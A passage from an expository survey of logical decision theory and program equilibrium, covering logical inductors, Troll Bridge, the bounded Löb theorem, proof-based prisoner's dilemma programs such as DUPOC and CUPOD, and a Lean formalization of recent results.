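| **Programs that never halt** | assigns their missing probability arbitrarily | leaves their missing probability out |
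| **Agents' initial beliefs** | can differ | must be the same |
| **Planning** | can look infinitely far ahead | can look only a finite number of steps ahead |

With either device, agents that plan far enough ahead converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does best according to its own beliefs. But agents that always plan a fixed number of steps ahead may never reach this equilibrium, even if they have a grain of truth. This result disproved a conjecture about an earlier self-predicting agent.

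*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) connects this equilibrium to agents that learn predictive models from data. If their training converges and their models perfectly predict the data they generate, their behavior is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. The paper also notes that this kind of equilibrium doesn't require accurate beliefs about actions the agents never take. Two agents that always defect can therefore be in equilibrium if each wrongly believes that the other would defect even in response to cooperation. Like Demski and Garrabrant's agent that never turns right, they never take the action that would correct their beliefs.

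Research on prediction with these oracles continued with *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), which appeared in November.

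## Betting on one's own choice with logical induction, from 2016

No program can compute a reflective oracle, so a real agent needs another way to form beliefs about programs that may be predicting it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable way to do this. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities daily as a slow theorem prover outputs new theorems. FairBot treats every opponent it has no proof about as a defector. An agent with a logical inductor can instead have what Levine calls graded confidence about an unfamiliar program before it has any proof.

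### Prices on sentences

The probability of a sentence works like the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. By day n, the theorem prover might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A trader can be any program that uses the prices so far to compute its buy and sell orders for day n in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

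A trader exploits the market if, given the theorems published so far, the amount it could lose is limited but the amount it could gain is not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Once the prover publishes the theorem, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If PA proves "X or Y" but neither X nor Y, then ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten of Y at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

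A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists for any theorem prover and give an algorithm for it. If a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, the inductor learns to price each new one near $1, even if the prover hasn't yet proved it and however long its proof is. Otherwise a trader could exploit the market by buying the underpriced theorems. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7".

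The inductor also learns to expect that no search of a given length will find a contradiction in PA. But the price of the general sentence "PA is consistent" never converges to $1, because PA doesn't prove it.

### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and a share pays $1, so traders should buy. At 90 cents, the sentence is false and a share pays nothing, so they should sell.

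Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 80 cents as n grows, and that the same holds for any threshold p between 0 and 1. The price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The sentence looks 80% likely to be true to such a trader, so 80 cents is a fair price. Traders would buy if it looked more likely than that and sell if it looked less likely.

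This works because the definition requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. If a trader bought at any price below 80 cents and sold at any other price, the market would have no price at which it could settle. If the trader's orders change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The reflective oracle's rule for ties removes a similar jump by allowing random answers.

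The same result covers a program that does the opposite of what the inductor predicts. Suppose that each day a program returns C if the price of "this program returns C today" is below 50 cents, and D otherwise. The price converges to 50 cents. The program still returns a definite action every day, but no efficient trader can profit by predicting it.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it is extremely slow and its guarantees hold only in the long run. It also doesn't make decisions.

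### A false belief that costs nothing

The obvious way to turn a logical inductor into an agent is to have it take the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking it. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) applied this rule to a 5-and-10 problem that the agent faces every day. The utility is a tenth of the amount taken, so the 5 yields 0.5 and the 10 yields 1.

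With some logical inductors, this agent ends up always taking the 5. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and makes conditional bets, which are canceled if their condition is false. A trader can bet on X given Y at a price of q by buying one share of "X and Y" and selling q shares of Y. If Y is false, all these shares are worthless and the trader owes nothing.

The wealthy trader bets that the utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes the 5, and about 0 if it takes the 10. No other trader has enough money to move these prices much, so the agent takes the 5. The bet about the 5 is accurate, and the bet about the 10 is called off because the agent didn't take the 10. The trader has lost nothing and can make the same bets the next day. A trader that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would lose money to the others, but this trader's false belief about the 10 is never tested.

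Sam Eisenstat, a researcher who worked on these problems with Garrabrant, pointed out in a comment that this example has an easy fix. PA can prove what each action yields, so the agent would take the 10 if its inductor gave probability 1 to everything already proved and kept its prices consistent with propositional logic. The obstacle remains in problems where the agent can't prove the consequences of its actions and has to learn them from experience. Another commenter suggested giving money to traders who bet that the agent might take the 10. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't help, because the wealthy trader loses money only when the agent takes the 10.

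### Forced exploration

The usual repair is to make the agent try every action now and then. As *Embedded Agency* explains, an agent that does this can learn what its actions lead to if it plays similar games often enough. Garrabrant's version uses the inductor's own prices in place of dice, with ε standing for a small number such as 0.01:

```
Agent, on each day:
    if the probability that I take the 5 is below ε, take the 5
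    if the probability that I take the 10 is below ε, take the 10
    otherwise, take whichever has the higher expected utility
```

An agent that prefers the 10 takes the 5 exactly when the price of "I take the 5" is below ε. That makes "I take the 5" the self-referential sentence again, so its price converges to ε, and traders can't predict the days on which the agent explores. An agent that prefers the 5 explores the 10 in the same way. On the days it takes the 10, it gets a utility of 1, and the wealthy trader loses its bets. Garrabrant concludes that the agent learns to take the 10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

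Exploration can be dangerous. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski notes that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

Exploration can also mislead the agent if other agents respond to what they expect it to do. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to copy it, and both start by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee an exploratory defection, so it cooperates on that day and the agent gets 3 instead of 2. The agent learns that defecting scores higher and does it more often. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too. Now when the agent explores by cooperating, it gets −1 instead of 0, which strengthens its belief that defecting is better, and both players end up with 0.

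Garrabrant gives a version of Newcomb's problem with the same flaw. The agent receives the amount it takes, plus 100 times the inductor's probability that it takes the 5. (Garrabrant divides the total by 1,000.) With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are:

| | Takes the 5 today | Takes the 10 today |
|---|---|---|
| **Usually takes the 5** | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| **Usually takes the 10** | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

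Whatever its habit, the agent learns from experience that taking the 10 yields 5 more than taking the 5. It therefore learns to take the 10 and usually gets 11, although an agent in the habit of taking the 5 would usually get 104. The agent can't discover the value of that habit by exploring, because a single exploratory act doesn't change the prediction.

*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposed a different scheme, which rewards traders for predicting what would follow from each action an agent could have taken. Another idea, from August 2017, was to let the fraction of exploratory days fall toward zero. This reduces the harm from bad experiments, but an exploratory move that nobody can foresee still doesn't show how others would respond if the agent made that move regularly.

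### A bit the predictor doesn't know

Garrabrant's other obstacle arises even if the predictor can foresee exploration. Each day the agent learns a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor is much more powerful than the agent and knows what it would do in either case, but doesn't know b. The agent takes the 5 or the 10. If b = 1, it also gets a bonus of 100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the 5 if b had been 0. If the predictor is always right, the agent's four policies yield:

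| If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| takes the 10 | takes the 10 | (10 + 10) / 2 = 10 |
| takes the 5 | takes the 10 | (5 + 110) / 2 = 57.5 |
| takes the 5 | takes the 5 | (5 + 105) / 2 = 55 |
| takes the 10 | takes the 5 | (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 |

The agent learns the first policy. When b = 0 there is no bonus to win, so it takes the 10. When b = 1 it can't change what it would have done if b had been 0, so it takes the 10 again. Yet before learning b, it would choose to commit to taking the 5 whenever b = 0. Garrabrant considers it a bad sign if an agent would want to replace the decision theory it follows.

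Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. People with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer certain questions, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have a secret. Poker players face the same problem in every hand.

An updateless agent would go back to its initial beliefs about b and choose the second policy. But a logical inductor's beliefs don't come from updating a fixed set of initial probabilities, so it has no comparable starting point to go back to. Garrabrant reports that one attempt to supply one, universal inductors, doesn't work for this purpose. An agent using a logical inductor could still choose its policy at an early stage of the inductor's calculations, but it isn't clear how early that should be.

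### The troll under the bridge

Forced exploration and the chicken rule both make an agent sometimes take an action for a reason other than its consequences. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a problem, due to Eisenstat, in which this can harm the agent. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and staying 0.

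In the simplest version, the agent searches for a PA proof of "if I cross, the utility is 10", crosses if it finds one, and otherwise stays. Faulty logic here means an inconsistency in PA, so the bridge is safe if PA is consistent. Apart from the payoffs, this is the same pair of programs as in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The proof there relied on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Demski's proof uses Löb's theorem and, with small changes, also works for agents that reason with probabilities.

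Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". The following argument can be carried out in PA:

1. Suppose that P has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if its search succeeds, so PA also proves that crossing yields 10.
3. From these two theorems, PA proves that the agent does not cross. But PA can also trace the successful search, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
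4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true, which means that PA ⊢ □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.

If PA also proved that crossing yields 10, the agent would cross, and step 3 would produce a contradiction. PA is consistent, so it has no such proof. The agent therefore stays and gets 0, while a one-line program that always crosses would get 10.

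Demski doesn't blame this agent for staying, because it takes no action without a proof, and PA can't prove that PA is consistent. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong, since it should be unsure.

### An agent that could take the risk

An agent with probabilities should do better. If it thinks the bridge will blow up with probability q, crossing is worth 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q, so it should cross whenever q is below ½. Demski gives such an agent a chicken rule, so that it never has to divide by a probability of zero, and the troll punishes crossing by that rule:

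```
Agent:
    if my probability of crossing is 0, cross
    if my probability of staying is 0, stay
    otherwise, cross only if crossing has the higher expected utility

Troll:
    blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because of its first line
```

Assume that the agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. With P as before:

1. Suppose that P has a proof and that the agent crosses.
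2. The agent is certain of P, so if its probability of crossing is above 0, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It would not cross for the sake of expected utility.
3. It must therefore have crossed because its probability of crossing was 0.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. So PA ⊢ □P → P, and by Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.

The agent becomes certain that crossing would get it −10, so it stays. Its initial confidence in PA and the size of the loss make no difference. The agent would give up a chance of gaining 10 to avoid losing even 0.000001 in the explosion.

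Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. According to Demski, an agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then discover the proof and never cross again. Demski leaves out the details.

The commenter Andrew Jacob Sauer doubts that the argument works for agents with limited computing power. If □ means "provable in PA", such an agent may not have found the proof of P yet, so it may still cross because crossing looks better, and step 2 fails. If □ means "provable within the agent's search", the search can prove only finitely many things, and the ordinary Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Versions of the theorem exist for proofs of limited length, so the argument may still work, but the limited case needs its own proof.

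### Is staying a mistake?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* found the first agent's reasoning perfectly sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA would then be inconsistent and the bridge would blow up, so the agent should not cross.

Demski compares this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player thinks, "Only bad players put their queen in danger, and a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so I had better not." Demski later conceded that a move that already looks foolish can be evidence that one will play badly afterwards. But that inference makes no sense if the move looks foolish only because one expects to play badly after making it.

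Demski also conceded that the proof-based agent may be reasoning sensibly, since it would never take a risk unless something had gone wrong. This defense doesn't apply to the agent with probabilities, because it could have crossed as a calculated risk. Its only reason to think crossing foolish is the circular proof.

Another commenter argued that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should expect an explosion, but that the agent itself, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski makes a similar point with the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. The theory still advises against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Crossing is likewise evidence of bad logic but doesn't cause it.

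Some defenders of proof-based decision theory reply that the agent's action controls whether PA is consistent, and Demski regards this as the crux of the dispute. The claim is hard to accept, because PA is consistent whatever the agent does. The theorem "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10" is true only because the agent stays. The agent with probabilities therefore reasons validly but decides badly, since a program that simply crosses gets 10 when it faces the same troll.

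Giving up the chicken rule would let spurious proofs back in, and Demski thinks those are much more common than trolls. One commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. Demski answered that it is hard to stop at the right moment, because the proof is short and an agent needs to think for some time before its beliefs are reasonable at all. Being less strict about logic can also block the proof, but *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls this unprincipled, because making the agent's beliefs more accurate would then make its decisions worse.

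### Demski's proposal

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes giving the agent two kinds of expectation. A conditional expectation is what the agent would expect if it learned that it takes an action. A counterfactual expectation is what it expects the action to bring about, and the agent uses this one to choose. Demski argues that the two should be equal, because otherwise a bookmaker could offer the agent a set of bets that is sure to lose it money. But the agent should not calculate one from the other.

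Suppose an agent at the troll's bridge has conditional and counterfactual expectations that are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. To apply Löb's theorem, PA must prove that if P is provable, then P is true. If P were provable, the conditional expectation of crossing would fall to −10, but the counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent might then cross because it expected a good result, which is not a dumb reason, and the bridge would hold. So the argument fails at step 2, P is never proved, and the two expectations never actually differ.

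A troll could instead punish anyone who crosses when the two expectations differ. Demski considers this problem unfair, since an agent whose expectations always agree won't cross, and the troll would blow up all the others. One critic objected that the agent must be able to ignore a proof about its own action. Demski accepts this as a drawback necessary for crossing, and argues that an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges has good evidence for its expectation.

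The difficulty is making the two expectations agree in practice when logic doesn't force them to. Demski illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the visible box holds $1 and the second box may hold $10. Suppose the agent takes only the second box and gets $10. If it believes that the contents don't depend on its choice, it concludes that taking both would have yielded $11. It never takes both boxes in that situation, so nothing corrects this belief, and a trader who bet that taking both would yield only $1 loses the money.

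Demski would therefore prefer conditional bets, which return the money if the agent doesn't take the action. But the usual kind, built from shares in "X and Y", responds to proofs in the way that causes the trouble at the bridge. The proposal requires a new kind of bet that the market treats as basic, so that a proof of "if Y, then X" does not automatically settle the bet on X given Y. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat thought somebody might already have worked out something similar, but they could not quickly reconstruct it.

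Demski would also replace forced exploration with experiments that the agent chooses because it expects to learn something useful, so the agent could avoid pressing the button that destroys the world. The agent would not be updateless, so it would still lose the bonus in the problem with the hidden bit. Demski thought these ideas had a high chance of basically solving the problem of counterfactuals, but had not yet constructed an agent that uses them.

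## Cooperation by proof with limited computation, from 2016

A real program has no halting oracle, so it can't search for a proof forever as FairBot does. It has to stop at some point and take a default action. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves that two FairBots with a limit on their search still cooperate if the limit is high enough. One might expect them to defect, since two copiers with a time limit do.

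### Löb's theorem for short proofs

The limit is a proof budget of k symbols. Counting lines instead would be misleading, because a single line could be too long for any computer to store. As before, □ₖP is the statement that P has a proof of at most k symbols. Let S be the theory in which the programs search for proofs, and let p(k) be a statement that mentions k, such as "two FairBots with budget k cooperate". In its simplest form, the theorem is:

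By the bounded Löb theorem, if S proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k above some number, then S proves p(k) for all k above some possibly larger number.

Critch and colleagues list four conditions on S:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof.
- There is a constant e such that, for any proof of n symbols, S can prove in at most e × n symbols that the proof is valid.

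The argument follows the proof of the ordinary theorem but keeps track of lengths. It needs a length much greater than log k and much less than k, such as √k.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a statement L(k) that S proves equivalent, for all k at once, to "if L(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k)".
2. Suppose L(k) has such a proof. S can confirm this in at most e√k symbols. The proof of L(k) and the confirmation combine into a proof of p(k) with about (1 + e)√k symbols, plus a multiple of log k for writing out k.
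3. For large k, this total is less than k, so □ₖp(k) is true. By the theorem's assumption, so is p(k).
4. Steps 2 and 3 establish "if L(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k)", which is what L(k) amounts to. S therefore proves L(k) for all large k, in a single proof of fixed length.
5. Substituting a particular k into this proof adds only a multiple of log k symbols. For large k, the result has fewer than √k symbols, so L(k) has a proof of the required length, and p(k) follows.

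### A missing condition

Critch stated the theorem more generally, with a function f(k) in place of the budget k. If S can check proofs as efficiently as the fourth condition requires, f(k) only has to grow faster than every multiple of log k. Levine reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on July 28, 2026. Levine calls the requirement "internal domination", which suggests that S itself has to prove that f grows fast enough.

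An example shows why the theorem needs such a condition. Let f(k) be the output of a procedure that checks every proof of up to k symbols, returns 0 if one of them proves 0 = 1, and otherwise returns k. If S is consistent, the procedure always returns k, so f grows fast enough. But S can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof of at most f(k) symbols, because either no proof of up to k symbols proves 0 = 1, or f(k) is 0 and no proof is that short. So S proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then 0 = 1", because it can disprove the first half. The uncorrected theorem would imply that S proves 0 = 1. The corrected theorem doesn't apply, because S would have to prove its own consistency to show that f keeps growing.

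Programs that search up to a plainly stated limit, such as k or k/2, don't have this problem.

### Two programs against their own copies

DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is Critch and colleagues' name for the version of FairBot with a budget. Its mirror image is CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection".

```
DUPOC(k), given the opponent's text:
    search for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent returns C against me
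    if the search succeeds, return C
    otherwise, return D

CUPOD(k), given the opponent's text:
    search for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent returns D against me
    if the search succeeds, return D
    otherwise, return C
```

The budget can determine the result even against a very simple opponent. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because proving that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 symbols. With a budget of a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

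Critch and colleagues asked a total of around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC does against a copy of itself when k is very large, say 10¹². After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and DUPOC would defect.

The most common reason was that a proof of cooperation would have to show that DUPOC finds a proof that DUPOC finds a proof, and so on forever, which no budget could fit. The programs are deterministic and always stop, so they return one particular letter, even though both answers may seem possible because each is consistent with the code. If no short proof exists, that letter is the default.

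Two DUPOCs cooperate when k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement "DUPOC(k) returns C against DUPOC(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds it and DUPOC(k) returns C, so p(k) is true. This argument can be formalized in S using the source code, so S proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. By the bounded Löb theorem, p(k) holds for all large enough k.

The same argument with D in place of C shows that two CUPODs defect against each other, because CUPOD's proof of defection is self-fulfilling, just as DUPOC's proof of cooperation is. This happens even though CUPOD seems more cooperative than DUPOC, since it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

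Critch and colleagues recommend that institutions adopt a DUPOC-like policy before opening their records to each other. An institution that cooperates only because it can't foresee betrayal may defect once it understands its partner better, and the partner may do the same. Companies don't search for formal proofs, so the theorems support this advice only by analogy.

### How widely DUPOC cooperates

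DUPOC's opponent doesn't have to be a copy of it or have the same budget. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a sufficiently short proof that its opponent cooperates. The maximum proof length is k + G(n), where n is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other when both their budgets are large, whatever languages they are written in.

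DUPOC cooperates only if it can verify with a short proof that its opponent will cooperate. It defects against an opponent whose code is too complicated for such a proof, even if that opponent would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it rewards programmers for writing clear programs.

They also describe a randomized version that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.99, both figures are about 0.98.

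### Ten open problems

DUPOC looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates unconditionally. Critch and colleagues also define two programs that look for proofs of conditional statements:

- CIMCIC cooperates if it proves, within its budget, "if I return C, the opponent returns C". The name stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent".
- DIMCID defects if it proves, within its budget, "if I return C, the opponent returns D". Otherwise it cooperates.

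Two CIMCICs cooperate for large k, although they seem likely to get stuck, each waiting for the other to go first. A short proof that both cooperate would, with a few more lines, also prove the condition that each is checking, so the bounded Löb theorem applies. CIMCIC and DUPOC also cooperate with each other for large k. CIMCIC would be equivalent to FairBot if proof length were unlimited, for the same reason that the Payorian FairBot is, but the two may differ under a limit because converting one condition into the other uses up symbols.

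Critch and colleagues could not determine the results of some other matches and left ten open problems. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues took up several of them for one choice of S.

| Open problem of 2022 | Result in Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1. Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself | not addressed |
| 2. Find when a population with DUPOCs comes to reward cooperation that is easy to verify | experiments, but no general conditions |
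| 3. DUPOC against CUPOD | DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates |
| 4. Run two DUPOCs on an ordinary computer | not attempted |
| 5. CUPOD against CIMCIC | depends on two unanswered questions about proof length |
| 6. DUPOC against DIMCID | both defect |
| 7. Extend the bounded theorem to the whole logic of □, keeping track of lengths | not addressed |
| 8. Make the Haskell program for modal agents report the proof lengths they need | not addressed |
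| 9. Build a PrudentBot with a budget | built, but some of its results are unknown |
| 10. Build a program that aims for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, in a game with a third and more harmful action | not addressed |

### Exchanging the two actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD and CUPOD cooperates. The programs are mirror images, which suggests that they do opposite things, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC would be the one to defect. But Critch and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this argument. Exchanging C and D turns DUPOC's code into CUPOD's, but it doesn't exchange the letters inside the proof checker, which may handle them differently. For example, if the system represented C as 0 and D as 1, a proof about C might be slightly shorter than the matching proof about D, and only the shorter one might fit the budget.

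Duclaux and colleagues remove this difference by design. Their S is PA with two additional constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. The mirror image of this axiom is also an axiom.

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two constants throughout. PA's own axioms don't mention them, the extra axiom becomes its mirror image, and the rules of logic treat all constants alike. The result is therefore a valid proof of the same length.
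2. So a statement has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when its mirror image does.
3. DUPOC searches for a proof of "CUPOD returns C against DUPOC". The mirror image of this statement is "DUPOC returns D against CUPOD", which CUPOD tries to prove. Either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DUPOC would return C and CUPOD would return D. This is impossible, because DUPOC cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent cooperates, and S proves only truths.
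5. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. DUPOC returns D and CUPOD returns C.

Step 3 depends on how S refers to programs. Duclaux and colleagues build each program's name from a template that contains the two constants, so exchanging the constants turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's. If a sentence named DUPOC by a plain code number, the exchange would leave the number unchanged, and the sentence would still be about DUPOC.

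The result holds for every budget k. DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1. CUPOD cooperates, but no proof of this fits within DUPOC's budget. The theorem covers only systems with this symmetry, so the conjecture remains unproved for an arbitrary S.

### DIMCID never cooperates

Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against CooperateBot when k is large. Critch and colleagues had set this case as an exercise, marked "easy", and answered that both cooperate. Their answer seems right because CooperateBot never defects, so it is hard to see how DIMCID could prove that cooperating would lead CooperateBot to defect. But DIMCID is IndignationBot with a proof budget, and it fails for the same reason. If there were a short proof that DIMCID defects, adding a few symbols would turn it into a proof of the condition DIMCID checks, so DIMCID would find that proof and defect. By the bounded Löb theorem,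 such a proof fits the budget for all large k, whatever the opponent's code.

This also determines the outcome of the match between DUPOC and DIMCID. DIMCID defects, so the statement that it cooperates is false and has no proof of any length, so DUPOC finds no proof and defects too.

### Proving that a search fails

A proof that fulfills itself can fit within the budget of the program that searches for it. It is harder to prove within the same budget that another program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a diagonal program called AntiBot:

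```
AntiBot(k), given the opponent's text:
    search for a proof of at most k symbols that I return D against myself
    if the search succeeds, return C
    otherwise, return D
```

Suppose AntiBot plays itself.

1. If there were a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot returns D, AntiBot would find it and return C. The proof would then have proved a falsehood, so it can't exist.
2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot returns D.
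3. Suppose every failed search had a proof, within the same budget, that the program takes its default action. For AntiBot, this would be a proof of at most k symbols that it returns D, which step 1 has ruled out.

So proving the result of a failed search of budget k may take more than k symbols. A proof that went through every possible text one at a time would be enormously long. The AntiBot example doesn't show how much longer than k the shortest proof has to be.

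The answer depends on how long a proof must be to show that S has no short proof of a contradiction. If S had one, it would have short proofs of everything, and no search would fail. A proof that some search of budget k fails can therefore be extended, in a few lines, to a proof that S has no proof of a contradiction up to nearly k symbols long. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, found that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε above 0. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it is still unknown whether a proof of about n symbols exists. They call this the bounded consistency problem.

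One of their examples is a program that cooperates with every opponent except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that its opponent's text is CUPOD's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC, the search fails, so the program cooperates. But to prove that the program cooperates, DUPOC must prove within k symbols that a search of budget k fails. If such a proof fits, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DUPOC defects while the other program cooperates.

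### A PrudentBot that may never cooperate

PrudentBot cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. The original version uses PA+1 for the second check, because PA cannot prove that another program's search through all PA proofs will fail. Duclaux and colleagues build a version that makes both checks in S with a budget of k. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should, but its results against several other programs depend on the bounded consistency problem. In this table, PrudentBot's action comes first:

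| Opponent | If the proof that a search fails is too long | If the proof fits the budget |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| DUPOC | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |
| CUPOD | D, C | D, D |

DUPOC defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and PrudentBot must prove this failure before cooperating with DUPOC. If the proof is too long, PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues pair it with, including a copy of itself. They have solved the 2022 problem, which was only whether a bounded PrudentBot exists, but they have not shown that the program keeps the original's main advantage over DefectBot. Giving the second check a much larger budget might serve the same purpose as PA+1.

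The match between CUPOD and CIMCIC involves two such questions. Critch and colleagues had already ruled out the result in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates, because CUPOD never defects against a cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues show what decides between the other three for large k:

| Does CIMCIC prove that its cooperation implies CUPOD's? | Does CUPOD prove that CIMCIC defects? | CUPOD | CIMCIC |
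|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | C | C |
| no | yes | D | D |
| no | no | C | D |

A "yes" in either column would give a proof of a statement close to Con(k), only slightly longer than k symbols. Proving that either search succeeds is therefore at least as hard as settling the bounded consistency problem by showing that such short proofs exist.

Duclaux and colleagues analyzed all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program against itself. They settled 69, and the other nine depend on whether proofs that a search fails fit within the budget. Unless they state otherwise, they assume that these proofs don't fit, but none of their theorems relies on this assumption.

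The assumption somewhat affects the results of their population experiments. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and let programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. Under the opposite assumption, 959 ended in full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting at the end of the simulation. These experiments bear on the second problem of 2022, but they cover only a small, hand-picked set of programs. The same paper also reports tests of programs with only partial information about each other.

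### The proofs in Lean

Experts can easily get these arguments wrong, as the mistaken claim that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore formalized the programs, the proof system and all their results in Lean. They designed the definitions and the main statements, and language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the code. Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the agents, but they still have to check that the ten definitions behind the results mean what they should. The results also depend on an existing Lean library for mathematical logic.

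The formalization of S took about two months and has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. About 96,000 of the lines, or 60%, establish how many symbols S needs to verify its own proofs. Critch and colleagues had assumed that checking a proof of n symbols takes at most a fixed multiple of n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their S, a polynomial that grows roughly like n¹⁶. This is enough because the argument for the bounded Löb theorem can use proofs far shorter than √k. If their length is a power of log k, its sixteenth power is still much smaller than k for large enough k.

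The formalization establishes what the programs would do without running them. Duclaux and colleagues note that the searches are finite, but call them computationally impractical.

### What a search would cost

The theorem guarantees that two DUPOCs cooperate above some budget k, but nobody has calculated a usable value for that budget. The degree-16 bound suggests it is very large. Even if every constant in the argument were 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ would have to be less than k, which, except at very small k, is true only above about 3 × 10³². The real threshold could be far lower, because the bound is only an upper limit on the computation needed to check proofs.

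A naive search for proofs also takes time exponential in the length limit. The sample code by Critch and colleagues tries every text made from 100 printable characters, so a limit of 20 characters means about 10⁴⁰ texts. Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2019 that programs could cooperate with less computation by simulating each other.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If DUPOC tried the known proof of its own cooperation first, two copies would finish in a fraction of a second. More generally, programs could use the heuristics of existing proof software, and they conjecture that two DUPOCs could then cooperate on an ordinary retail computer. They acknowledge a trade-off between speed and how much the two programs' code may differ. A stored proof about one program doesn't help against an unfamiliar one, and CliqueBot has a similar limitation.

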